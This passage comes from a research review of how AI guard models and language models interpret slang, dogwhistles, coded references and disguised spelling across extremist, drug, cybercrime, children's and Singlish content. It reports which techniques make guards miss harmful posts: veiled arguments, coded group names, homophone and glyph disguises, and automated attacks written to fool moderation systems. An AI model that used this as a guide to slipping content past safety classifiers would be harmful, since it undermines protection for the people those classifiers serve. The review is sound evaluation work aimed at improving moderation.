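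In the largest Chinese test, *CNeo-Bench*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to define 4,759 new expressions. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, got 68% right, and three native speakers averaged 86% on a sample. Among the smaller models, Gemma 3 12B got 23% and Llama 3.2 11B got 13%. The researchers did not split the results by training cutoff, so it is unclear how many failures involved expressions that were too recent and how many involved ones that were merely obscure.

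CNeo-Bench is one of the few tests that show whether models from different companies have the same vocabulary gaps. GPT-5.1 failed on 49.1% of the expressions, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 44.7% and Kimi-K2.5 on 32.3%. If their failures were independent, all three would fail on about 7% of the expressions (0.491 × 0.447 × 0.323 = 0.071), but all three failed on 22% (1,058 expressions). For more than two-thirds of the expressions that Kimi-K2.5 failed on, both other models failed too.

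Some of this overlap may come from faulty reference definitions, which would make every model look wrong at the same time. Still, the overlap supports the suspicion that base models from different companies share many gaps because they learn from much the same public web.

Context closed part of the shared gap. When Zhao and colleagues supplied one example sentence, the three models got 37–50% of the expressions that all three had missed right, and with three sentences they got 53–67% right. A language model that had been given the definitions wrote those sentences, so they probably reveal more about meaning than real messages do. *KoNeoBench* (2026), a second Korean benchmark built from online news, also found that usage examples substantially improved performance.

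### Old words with new senses, and harmful words

KoAGE and KoNeoBench both exclude old words that have gained new senses, because it is hard to establish when a sense first appeared. This is a serious omission for research on guards, since much drug and extremist slang is made up of ordinary words with new meanings. Little can therefore be learned about such slang from KoAGE's before-and-after figures.

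The English and Chinese tests both include repurposed words, but their results differ. Zheng and colleagues found that models tended to define and translate these words literally. In their benchmark, "ice" can refer to petrol or diesel cars that block charging spots for electric ones, a meaning the word itself doesn't suggest. Among the Chinese expressions, repurposed words were no harder to define than coined ones. Qwen3 8B defined 34% of the 850 repurposed words and 31% of the coined ones. The different prompts may explain the conflicting results. The Chinese prompt described each term as a new word or internet slang, a cue to look past its ordinary meaning, while the English prompt only asked what the term was. A guard's situation is more like the English test.

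Models were much better at telling the two senses apart in use. Given four sentences containing the same word, three of them using its ordinary sense, Qwen3 8B picked the odd one out 90% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 93%. So a model that cannot define a slang sense can often tell that a word is not being used normally. Guards may therefore handle repurposed slang better than the definition scores suggest, although a guard checks one message at a time, without ordinary sentences for comparison.

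Nearly all the words in these benchmarks are also harmless. Mei and colleagues removed hate speech and sexually explicit entries, and Zhao and colleagues filtered out harmful content. Kim and colleagues kept a few terms for sexual services and abuse but did not report scores for them. Models may be worse at interpreting harmful slang than harmless slang of the same age, because some developers remove offensive pages before training. C4, a web collection used to train the first LLaMA models, excludes pages that contain obscene words. But press coverage could make some drug and extremist terms easier for models to interpret, as it may have done for algospeak. Researchers have tested such vocabulary directly by giving models extremist slang together with example posts.

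## Tests of decoding extremist, drug and cybercrime slang

Members of extremist forums develop vocabularies that outsiders can barely follow. To test whether language models understand them, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) collected 19.4 million posts for *IYKYK* from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and the misogynist forum Incels. They tested seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families, including the two larger Gemma 2 models from which Google built ShieldGemma.

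All seven are general models, not guards, and researchers who tested drug, cybercrime and youth slang also used general models. Such tests can show which slang a guard's base model can probably decode, but not what the guard would flag.

### Two extremist vocabularies

Software first picked 3,050 words from each forum whose use suggested in-group slang. A sociology researcher who specialised in the community then checked each word against ten posts. On Incels, 1,401 of the words were in-group terms, compared with 399 on Stormfront. Each model had to make the same yes-or-no judgement. Llama 3.3 70B did best on both forums, with an F1 of 80.0% on Incels and 64.4% on Stormfront. Larger models generally beat smaller ones, which puts guards at a disadvantage, since most are small.

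The gap between the forums exists partly because 46% of the Incels words are in-group terms, compared with 13% of the Stormfront words. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 63% on Incels but only 23% on Stormfront. Relative to those baselines, the Stormfront result is more impressive.

The Incels vocabulary is also easier to recognise because its users keep building new words from the same few parts, such as "-cel" for a type of incel (a "tallcel" is a tall incel). A model that has learned these parts can recognise new words that contain them. Seven such parts appear in 570 of the 1,401 terms, and when de Kock and colleagues left out those 570, the best F1 fell from 80.0% to 71.0%. About half of that fall would probably have happened whichever 570 terms they removed. If precision and recall were both 80%, removing 570 in-group terms at random would lower F1 to 75%, because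 the number of correct answers would fall while the number of false alarms stayed the same.

Familiar word parts were less useful for working out what a term means. Llama 3.3 sometimes interpreted "-cel" as related to excelling, and it defined terms without the common parts about as well as terms with them.

For this second test, Llama 3.3 wrote definitions of 300 terms per forum and experts graded them. When the prompt contained only the word and a note that it was in-group language, the model defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With the forum's name and ten posts containing the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. On Stormfront it reached 73.5% with ten posts, not much better than with one. De Kock and colleagues suspect this is because Stormfront's users rely more on acronyms and symbols. Extra posts don't show what an acronym stands for if members never spell it out.

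A guard receives one conversation and rarely has ten posts to compare. A single post helped only slightly with Incels terms. Examples can also mislead. One Stormfront or Incels term is both the name of a military helicopter and a transphobic meme, and all ten posts supplied for it were about real helicopters.

Some of the errors would leave a guard with no basis for flagging a harmful post. When Llama 3.3 paraphrased one Incels post, for example, it turned a word for suicide into "forming romantic relationships" and a phrase for committing mass murder into emotional distress.

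### Old terms that filtering may have removed

The training cutoff is a poor explanation for these failures. Stormfront's posts go back to 2001 and those on Incels to 2017, and de Kock and colleagues set their software to favour words that had stayed in use. They point instead to the filtering of pretraining text, from which developers commonly remove toxic pages to make their models less likely to produce such language. This filtering may remove a forum and thousands of examples of its slang but leave a few news articles that explain its best-known terms. As a result, the training data could contain very few examples of even a twenty-year-old term.

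If developers filter training data in similar ways, base models from different companies would lack many of the same terms. Guards built on those models would then share gaps even though their base models differ, and the gaps would be no worse for terms that appeared after the training cutoff. A researcher who looked only for a rise in misses after the cutoff would overlook this cause.

So far the case for filtering has mostly been argued rather than tested. De Kock and colleagues cite several developers and researchers on the practice, but they did not compare a model trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text. In their closest experiment, they took XLM-T, a small multilingual model already trained on social media, and trained it further on about nine million posts from each forum by having it fill in hidden words. They then fine-tuned it on a separate set of annotated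 texts, mostly jihadist and alt-right.

The extra training usually helped in English. With posts from both forums, the average F1 across the six levels of the radicalization task rose from 56.4% to 60.0%. On the task of rating how urgently a text calls for intervention, it rose from 64.6% to 66.7%. The largest gain was 5.2 points, on the radicalization task, when the extra training used only Incels posts and the model also learned to identify each text's ideology. In French the posts helped little or not at all and sometimes lowered the score, as one would expect if the model was learning the language of forums that are about 90% English.

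The gains on hate speech were small and matched each forum's focus. Stormfront posts raised the score on anti-immigrant hate speech by 1.1 points but did not improve the score on misogynist hate speech. Incels posts raised the misogyny score by 1.1 points and slightly lowered the anti-immigrant score.

These results suggest that XLM-T had seen too little of this language and that more exposure helps. They don't show that filtering caused the gap, since a model can also lack forum posts because nobody collected them. Exposure to Incels posts also made the model better at rating jihadist and alt-right texts, so some of the benefit probably came from learning how people write on such forums rather than from particular terms.

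### Dogwhistles and knowledge that models don't use

Earlier work on dogwhistles gives some reason to doubt that missing text is the whole problem. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dogwhistles and asked GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, what they meant. They tried twelve prompts for each term, including some that defined "dogwhistle" and some that used "secretly" to hint at a hidden meaning.

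| Prompt | Answers containing the hidden meaning |
|---|---|
| Neither definition nor hint | 8.5% |
| Hint only | 29.6% |
| Definition only | 43.7% |
| Both | 54.3% |

GPT-3 produced the hidden meaning of 80.3% of the dogwhistles at least once, so it had learned most of them. But it rarely mentioned the hidden meaning unless the prompt suggested there was one. Guard prompts usually contain no such hint, so a guard could miss a dogwhistle that its base model can explain.

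GPT-3 decoded terms from political speeches in 56.0% of its answers, compared with 29.4% for terms that began online. Mendelsohn and colleagues thought its training data probably included right-wing extremist text, as GPT-2's had, but that it might simply have memorised articles exposing the terms. The second explanation fits the gap better, because journalists write more about politicians' language than about forum slang.

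Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Google's Perspective API, a moderation classifier that scores text for toxicity and is older and simpler than today's guards. They filled 237 hateful sentence templates with the plain name of a group, a slur or a dogwhistle. Perspective rated the sentences with dogwhistles as the least toxic. More surprisingly, it rated those with slurs as less toxic on average than those with plain group names, with the largest gap for antisemitic slurs. The researchers suggest that it may not have recognised some slurs as referring to a group at all. If so, a classifier can fail to recognise even old, openly hateful words.

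Later studies tested models on whole sentences and posts rather than isolated terms. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Mixtral could tell if a sentence contained a dogwhistle, mark the words and define them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), Patel, Mehta and Blackburn tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. The best F1 was only 66%, from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the researchers took its majority answer from 30 runs on each tweet.

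The model got that score with a prompt to check for sarcasm, coded language and quotation before answering. Telling a model what to look for again made a large difference. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, this prompt raised F1 by 13 points over a general instruction to think step by step.

Patel and colleagues also looked for posts that every model misclassified. Models flagged posts just because they contained offensive or stereotyped words, and even flagged typing errors and a proper name that resembled slurs. These are false alarms, but a model that relies mainly on whether words look offensive could also miss harmful posts that use harmless-looking words.

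*Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a different task. GPT-4o and a small Llama model classified reports of antisemitic incidents, and both showed a limited grasp of antisemitic symbolism and history. Adding definitions to the prompt helped most with incidents that involved rhetoric.

### Opioid slang with a harmless double

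Much drug slang consists of ordinary words, a kind of slang that Kim and colleagues left out of their Korean benchmark. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026), Carpenter, Samori and colleagues tested whether models could tell when such words referred to opioids. They took every tweet containing "fenty" (fentanyl or a make-up brand) or "smack" (heroin or a blow) from a random 1% sample of September 2022 tweets. About 7% of the 492 "fenty" tweets and 0.5% of the 5,895 "smack" tweets concerned opioids.

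GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled these well. Their F1 scores ranged from 82% to 97% on "fenty" and from 54% to 86% on "smack". Flagging every tweet that contained the word would have scored 13% and 1%, respectively. The lower scores on "smack" came mostly from false alarms. All four models caught at least 23 of the 28 opioid tweets. Gemini caught 27 but also flagged 45 others, over half of which the human annotator had marked as unclear.

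These terms are well known, so Carpenter and colleagues also simulated slang that no model could have learned. They took 80 opioid tweets and 80 unrelated tweets containing eight ambiguous terms, and replaced each term with a Pokémon name. The models' F1 ranged from 89% to 100% before the swap and averaged 71% after it. Precision stayed at 98%, but recall was 59%.

This is one of the cleanest measurements of how much a single unknown word worsens a model's performance, because the rest of each tweet stayed the same. Carpenter and colleagues call the models' performance excellent, which is fair for tracking overdose trends, since a few tweets are enough to alert researchers to a new term. It also compares well with older software for finding new drug terms. In *Impromptu Cybercrime Euphemism Detection* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), four such detectors scored zero on rare euphemisms. But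 a guard with a recall of 59% would miss about four in ten harmful messages.

A guard would probably do worse than these models. The prompt asked specifically about opioid use and had the models reason before answering. On the 100 tweets Carpenter and colleagues used to develop the prompt, GPT-4 caught 87% of the opioid tweets when it answered immediately and all of them when it reasoned first. Guards that give their verdict in the first token can't reason first. But the Pokémon names may have made the test harder than real slang would. The models already associate these names with game characters, so the swap is closer to giving an old word a new meaning than to coining a word.

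The human labels aren't perfect either. One annotator labelled all the tweets that the researchers scored, and a second annotator agreed only moderately on a subset of 2,000 (kappa = 0.56). In one case, all four models were right and the label was wrong, because the annotator had not recognised the name of a company that used to make codeine cough syrup.

### Cybercrime chat on Discord

Chat messages can depend on earlier conversation more than tweets do. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) studied this with messages from 55 servers on the chat platform Discord, which they had found using keywords related to cybercrime and other harmful activity. They chose 100 messages because they looked hard to interpret. In 73 of them, at least one term had a meaning that Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, did not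 list.

They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the general models behind gpt-oss-safeguard. Each model explained every message twice, first with the message alone and then with the 20 messages before it and the 20 after. Three graduate students did the same, then tried again with the channel's full history, web searches and help from a language model. Three other students judged whether each explanation matched an agreed reference.

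| Reader | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and outside sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 41 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37 | 58 | not tested |
| Students (mean) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |

The figures are full matches out of 100. On single messages, the two models differed by only four, which could easily be chance. With the surrounding conversation included, the larger model did much better than the smaller one. Its advantage seems to come more from using context than from knowing more slang, so an operator who runs the small version of a guard may gain less from showing it the whole conversation.

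The comparison with people makes the models look better than they are. The students were in Japan and wrote their explanations in Japanese, while much of the slang was English, so their scores are a poor guide to how a native speaker or an experienced moderator would do. The same students also agreed on the reference explanations, which an information security expert then reviewed. Because the students could consult a language model during this work, some of the references may be biased towards a model's interpretation of the message.

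The models often misinterpreted coded phrases that also made sense literally. One message used the name of a common food as code for child sexual abuse material, and the model took it literally. Another used an abbreviation for a department store, which the model interpreted as a reference to discounts. The models made fewer mistakes on messages disguised with odd characters, as Fillies and colleagues had found with misinformation.

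Okatsu and colleagues also note that surrounding messages may not help. Several conversations often run through the same channel at once, so a model has to work out which lines belong together. A few messages stayed unclear even to students who had the full history and the web, because only a small group knew what they meant.

### Children's slang and hidden bullying

Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, studied the slang of people born from 2010 onwards. They collected 100 expressions from games, social media and video sites. They then asked four models, 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators what each expression meant, how its meaning varied between platforms and what harm it could do.

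| Group | Meaning | Variation between platforms | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young users | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models performed about as well as the adults. They interpreted most of the expressions correctly but identified fewer than half of the possible harms, even though they were prompted directly for safety concerns. They identified 66–76% of the risks in open insults but only 38–49% in hidden harassment. They did worst with expressions that had become harmful over time (32–42%).

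"Let him cook" shows why the models did so much worse at judging harm than at explaining meaning. Players say it to encourage someone who is doing well, but also to mock someone who is about to fail. The models in this study saw each expression without a conversation around it, so even a model that could define the phrase could not tell which use was meant. Their low scores on harm partly reflect the test and would probably improve if they saw real exchanges.

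Mehta and Giunchiglia marked the models' answers against interpretations that young users had validated. If they marked the young users' answers the same way, those users had a built-in advantage. They also named only the model families, not the versions, so readers can't tell which expressions were newer than a model's training cutoff.

### Unknown words, ordinary words and missing conversation

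Models seem to struggle most with slang whose meaning they don't know. An ordinary word used as slang is a serious obstacle only when the model doesn't know its hidden sense. The opioid tweets show this best, because the models handled ambiguous words well when they knew the drug sense, but recall dropped sharply when unfamiliar names replaced those words.

How much context helps depends on the vocabulary. Given ten posts and the name of the forum, Llama 3.3 closed 82% of the gap between its first score on Incels terms and a perfect score. Given 40 surrounding messages, gpt-oss-120b closed a third of its gap on Discord, and gpt-oss-20b closed only 12%. The comparison is rough, because Okatsu and colleagues picked difficult messages and the Incels posts all contained the term, whereas chat messages often don't. Still, it suggests that context helps most when people use a term repeatedly and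 openly, as on Incels, and least with abbreviations and private references.

Missing conversational context matters most for children's slang, where the words may be familiar and the harm lies in how someone uses them. Retraining a guard on new vocabulary would do little for such cases, but showing it more of the exchange might help.

All three problems could make guards built on different base models miss the same message. If two models' training data lacked the drug sense of a word, both will tend to choose its everyday meaning, and neither can detect mockery in a phrase without its context. The inheritance claim explains the first failure but not the second, which comes from what the operator gives the guard as input.

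## Benchmarks of guard models on local slang

Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, mixes English with Malay, Tamil and several kinds of Chinese, often in one sentence. Some of its slang, such as an ethnic slur taken from the initials of a trade agreement with India, may be absent from the standard English text that a model is trained on. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) built a small classifier from 138,000 Singaporean forum posts. On Singlish, it outperformed OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective API and the first Llama Guard, and they reported a 14% lead over the existing services in telling safe posts from unsafe ones.

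The same government agency, GovTech, later produced a public benchmark called RabakBench. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 13 moderation systems, eight of them open guard models. This test recorded what the guards flagged, while the decoding tests on extremist and drug slang could only suggest what a guard might understand.

### How RabakBench was built

RabakBench has 1,341 Singlish items, each with Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions, for a total of 5,364. Some are comments from local web forums, and others are queries the team made by rewriting such comments. The remaining 293 Singlish items (21.8%) came from automated attacks on five moderation systems: the original LionGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the services of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. One language model wrote Singlish messages to fool a system, and a second analyzed the results and suggested improvements.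 The attacks targeted both false alarms and misses, and a human reviewer removed messages that were nonsensical or unlike local usage.

Language models also labelled the data. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples, and the team picked the three models that best matched the human labels: Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each model agreed substantially with the human consensus (kappa of 0.68 to 0.72). A majority vote of the three then decided which of six harm categories applied to each item.

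GPT-4o mini translated the Singlish items into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using expert translations as examples. People rated its Chinese and Malay translations almost as highly as the experts' work. Its Tamil translations scored 2.49 out of 5, compared with 3.30 for the experts, so a guard's low score on Tamil may partly reflect poor translation. The translations are a weaker test of slang than the Singlish originals because they mainly test which languages a guard can handle.

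### A wide spread of scores

The table gives F1 for six of the open guards. The last column is calculated from the Singlish scores.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average | Harmful Singlish missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.04% | 82.47% | 84.28% | 83.26% | 82.26% | 15–35% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.73% | 86.64% | 81.57% | 76.67% | 81.65% | 10–31% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.53% | 54.20% | 65.92% | 73.77% | 63.61% | 43–57% |
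| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.76% | 53.05% | 52.81% | 46.84% | 51.37% | 51–62% |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.89% | 68.82% | 39.04% | 2.32% | 47.27% | 15–35% |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.28% | 58.15% | 36.15% | 43.54% | 45.03% | 65–73% |

PolyGuard 0.5B averaged 51.64% and ShieldGemma 9B 31.65%. The commercial services ranged from 21.54% for Amazon's to 69.54% for Google's Model Armor.

F1 mixes misses with false alarms, but it still limits how many misses a guard can have made. If a share π of the items is harmful and a guard's F1 is F, its recall is lowest when it never flags a harmless item and highest when it flags all of them:

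F / (2 − F) ≤ recall ≤ F / ((2 − F) × π)

In RabakBench, 76.6% of the items are harmful. Given that share, Llama Guard 3's F1 of 54.76% on Singlish implies that it missed between 51% and 62% of the harmful items (a recall of 38% to 49%).

Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard did not miss all the same harmful Singlish items. Llama Guard 3 missed at least 51% of the items and WildGuard missed at most 35%, so at least 16% of the items got past Llama Guard 3 but not WildGuard. The totals don't show how much their other misses overlap.

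WildGuard's average score of 47.27% is also easy to misread as a measure of how well it handles slang. Chua and colleagues contrast it with the 86.1% that WildGuard's developers reported on standard English benchmarks, but most of the drop comes from Malay and Tamil. WildGuard was trained on English data, so its problem there is the language rather than the slang. On Singlish, it scored 78.89%, about seven points below the English figure.

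### What the scores measure besides slang

Because 76.6% of the items are unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would have a precision of 76.6%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 87%. None of the eight open guards had an average F1 that high. The scores above 81% may reflect some understanding of Singlish, but they could also come from a tendency to flag. Chua and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

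WildGuard very probably owes some of its Singlish score to over-flagging. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave it 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs that the targeted communities have partly reclaimed. Members of those communities had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one. (Its developers designed it for requests to a chatbot, which these posts are not.)

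The guards' written policies also differ. An operator can give gpt-oss-safeguard any policy as text, and Chua and colleagues gave it RabakBench's own categories. For most other guards, they matched the existing categories to RabakBench's as closely as they could. Llama Guard 3 has no category for insults, so they used its defamation category. The model's F1 was 1.3% on Singlish insults, compared with 68.6% on self-harm, which its policy covers. gpt-oss-safeguard scored 68.0% on insults. The instructions for the labelling models classify swearing about a long queue as misconduct. A guard whose own policy allows such swearing could interpret the complaint correctly and still pass it.

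ShieldGemma's low score probably has as much to do with its threshold as with its vocabulary. Chua and colleagues used the usual cut-off of 0.5. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested guards in English and seven Southeast Asian languages and found that ShieldGemma 9B's F1 peaked at a cut-off of around 0.1. They also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all cut-offs. By that measure ShieldGemma 9B averaged 78.3 on prompts, close to Qwen3Guard's 79.5 and Llama Guard 3's 80.2. Their prompts contain less slang than RabakBench's, so the comparison is loose, but it seems unlikely that a guard scoring so close to the best there has a much smaller vocabulary than the others.

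The adversarial items are a smaller concern. They put Llama Guard 3 at a disadvantage to Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. But if the team spread its attacks evenly over the five targets, only about 59 items were aimed at Llama Guard 3, too few to explain the 24-point gap on Singlish.

The benchmark handles harmless idiom poorly. Singaporeans express frustration by talking about jumping onto the train tracks, and Chua and colleagues report that most guards flagged this as serious self-harm, though they give no rate. However, their labelling instructions include a sentence with the same idiom as an example of self-harm, so the benchmark may count such flags as correct.

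RabakBench also lacks plain-English versions of its items, so nobody can use it to check whether a guard model misses a Singlish item because it doesn't understand the words or because its policy doesn't cover the content.

### Guards with the same or related bases

DuoGuard 0.5B and PolyGuard 0.5B probably share a base model, since Tasawong and colleagues list the small PolyGuard as a Qwen version and general descriptions of DuoGuard name Qwen2.5 as its base. Yet DuoGuard scored 58.15% on the Chinese items, while PolyGuard scored 75.70%. As on the general benchmarks, a shared base doesn't determine how well a guard performs, even in Chinese, on which Alibaba trained Qwen heavily.

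PolyGuard's larger versions allow a comparison of guards with the same developer but different base models, Qwen and Ministral. On Tasawong and colleagues' prompts, the two averaged 77.6 and 78.4. The gap was wider on AI answers, at 71.7 and 74.6. Guards from one developer with different base models can therefore score closer together than guards from different developers with the same base model.

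Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 have related training data and the same category list, but different base models. Llama Guard 4 scored 12 points higher on RabakBench but about eight points lower on Tasawong and colleagues' measure, for both prompts and answers. In Tamil, Llama Guard 4's overall F1 was 27 points higher, but it scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and illegal activity. This suggests that the results differ because Llama Guard 4 flags more messages, often under the wrong category. That raises the score on a benchmark where three-quarters of the items are unsafe and a flag under any category counts.

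A guard can also perform differently from its base model. In Chance and Chang's tests, ShieldGemma recognised reclaimed slurs better than Gemma 2 did, though Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had F1 scores within 0.01 of each other. Adding a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. But its harm scores fell for derogatory posts as well as reclaimed ones, so it had mostly become more lenient. Every system agreed poorly with the community's judgement, with kappas between −0.10 and 0.30.

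All guards do seem to share a weakness on one part of SEA-SafeguardBench, which consists of requests for content that breaks local taboos, such as articles encouraging behavior that is unacceptable in a particular country. In English, the fine-tuned guards scored 83–94 on general harms but only 41–57 on these requests. Some of the drop comes from the labels. Annotators disagreed about many of these requests, and Tasawong and colleagues counted the disputed ones as safe. This lowers the share of harmful items, which in turn lowers the score that random guessing would earn.

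Tasawong and colleagues then told three general models to consider the norms of the country in question. A Gemma model with extra training on Southeast Asian text gained 7.3 points in the local languages, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o lost a little. This is consistent with the idea that an instruction helps only if pretraining supplied the knowledge, but the gain may have nothing to do with the regional text. Without the instruction, the regional model did no better than an ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, and the researchers did not try the instruction on that ordinary model.

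### Local training data and the pretrained model

*LionGuard 2*, the successor to LionGuard, gives better evidence that the pretrained model matters. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained only a small classifier on top of an embedding model, which converts text into a long list of numbers. They tried six embedding models with the same classifier and data. On Singlish RabakBench, F1 was 88.1% with OpenAI's large embedding model, 61.4% with a small Qwen3 model and 44.6% with Snowflake's. Since the embedding models weren't changed during training, the differences must come from what each had already learned, or from how much of it the numbers preserve.

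The ranking isn't stable, though. On the team's own test set the Qwen3 model came out ahead, with 87.2% to OpenAI's 77.0%.

The training data mattered at least as much. The classifier averaged 80.3% when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3% when trained only on public English safety datasets. This is roughly what we would expect if the inheritance claim is right, because ordinary safety data doesn't contain the missing slang. A modest amount of local data was also enough to supply what Llama Guard 3 lacked. Tan and colleagues trained small add-on matrices for it on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, and its F1 on Singlish RabakBench rose from 55.2% to 89.8%.

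Some of what the guard learned from the training data was surely the policy on what counts as unsafe. The training data and RabakBench use the same harm categories, and the same three language models labelled both. A guard trained on this data learns to count insults and swearing as unsafe, and it also learns any quirks in how those three models label text. Neither experiment separates these effects from learning new words.

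### Hostility without slurs or slang

Guards can also miss hate that uses only familiar words. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) define "soft hate" in *SoftHateBench* as hostility presented as reasonable argument. They took 4,745 hateful posts and had a language model work backwards from each post's hostile conclusion to a widely shared value and a claim about the targeted group. The new text contains only the value and the claim, and leaves the reader to draw the conclusion. Harder versions replace the group's name with a coded reference, or turn the argument into a social media post full of disclaimers and hints.

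The table gives the share of each kind that three small guards caught, along with Qwen3 4B, the general model behind the 4B Qwen3Guard.

| Model | Original hateful posts | Soft argument | Coded group name | Veiled post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2% | 61.1% | 37.0% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9% | 27.7% | 70.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.5% | 72.8% | 53.9% | 23.0% |

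All three guards caught fewer of the veiled posts than of the originals, but their failures followed different patterns. Qwen3Guard did best on coded group names, although one would expect these to defeat a model with gaps in its vocabulary. It caught more of them than its base model did, but far fewer of the openly hateful posts. Fine-tuning evidently changed the model's response to hate a good deal, improving detection of some posts and weakening it for others.

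When Su and colleagues then gave Qwen3 4B the unstated step of each argument, its recall on veiled posts rose from 23.0% to 92.4%. They conclude that models fail because they don't reconstruct the reasoning, although the added step also nearly states the hostility outright. Under either explanation, teaching the model new vocabulary would not have helped much.

Su and colleagues did not measure false alarms on harmless posts, so Qwen3 4B's advantage in recall could partly reflect a tendency to flag everything. In a sample of 500 veiled posts, human checkers found a hostile message in only 64%, so some of the guards' "misses" on such posts were defensible.

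### Disguised spelling

Writers can disguise a Chinese word and still be understood by replacing a character with one that sounds the same, splitting it into its visible parts, or building it from similar-looking symbols in other scripts. *ToxiCloakCN* (2024) found that sound-alike characters and emoji made offensive text significantly harder for models to detect. In *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), Guo, He and colleagues collected 500 real posts containing sound-alike substitutions from the platform RedNote.

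The most controlled study, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 general models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on original and visually disguised versions of the same Chinese texts. The disguises raised the miss rate by 6.1 points and the false positive rate by 4.7. Disguising the harmful words hurt performance more than disguising the words around them. People read the disguises easily, recovering the original characters 99% of the time when shown the disguised ones in isolation.

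Wang and colleagues did not test guard models. Guards may well do worse, since most are much smaller than the models tested. But the modest average effect agrees with the earlier English results, in which respelling was a weaker disguise than code words.

In a rougher test on Singlish that did include moderation systems, Tan and colleagues added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case to the RabakBench items. F1 fell by 1.5 points for LionGuard 2 and by 11.8 for OpenAI's moderation service, but rose by 5.8 for the original LionGuard. Random noise can't have made the Singlish clearer, so it most likely made the original LionGuard flag more items, which raises scores on this benchmark.

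### Commercial moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial services with more than five million queries in 2024. Two of its datasets allow a comparison between open and implicit hate in human-written text. Half of the items in each dataset are harmless.

| Service | Open hate: missed | Open hate: false alarms | Implicit hate: missed | Implicit hate: false alarms |
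|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8.1% | 7.5% | 25.1% | 12.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 1.8% | 58.4% | 22.4% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28.1% | 20.4% | 42.0% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.6% | 17.1% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Perspective API | 20.9% | 3.3% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the open hate, by 14 to 34 points. The posts with open hate were also longer, which may have made them easier to judge. Google's service missed the fewest hateful posts in both sets, but only because it also flagged at least half of the harmless posts.

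Hartmann and colleagues traced many errors to the names of groups. The services often treated a word such as "black" as a sign of hate, so they flagged harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people and missed hostile posts that named no group. The services don't all share a base model. According to Foo and Khoo, Perspective API uses models derived from BERT, which is older and much smaller than the models behind today's guards, while OpenAI's service uses a lightweight model of a different design. Similar training data may explain the shared errors, since hateful posts often name the groups they attack.

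## Experiments that give a guard the missing knowledge

If a base model permanently limits what its guards can recognise, a little extra training shouldn't close the gap. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) ran the closest test of this by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwan, where online slang mixes Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien, which people often write with characters borrowed for their sound. The guard's recall on harmful Taiwanese prompts rose from 56% to 94%.

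### A guard fine-tuned for Taiwan

Chu and colleagues took their prompts from two public collections. One contains questions that people asked an experimental Taiwanese chatbot, and the other contains post titles from Gossiping, a board on the discussion site PTT. The team used toxicity scores from two moderation services to select 2,939 prompts, which annotators then labelled. The annotators found 621 unsafe forum titles but only 48 unsafe chatbot questions. To get more unsafe questions, the team had an uncensored version of Qwen3 4B rewrite safe chatbot questions as unsafe ones, and annotators accepted 633 of the results.

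The team trained small add-on matrices on a single GPU, going through the data about once. They also trained two smaller versions with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. The test used 665 other prompts from the same pool, 133 of them harmful.

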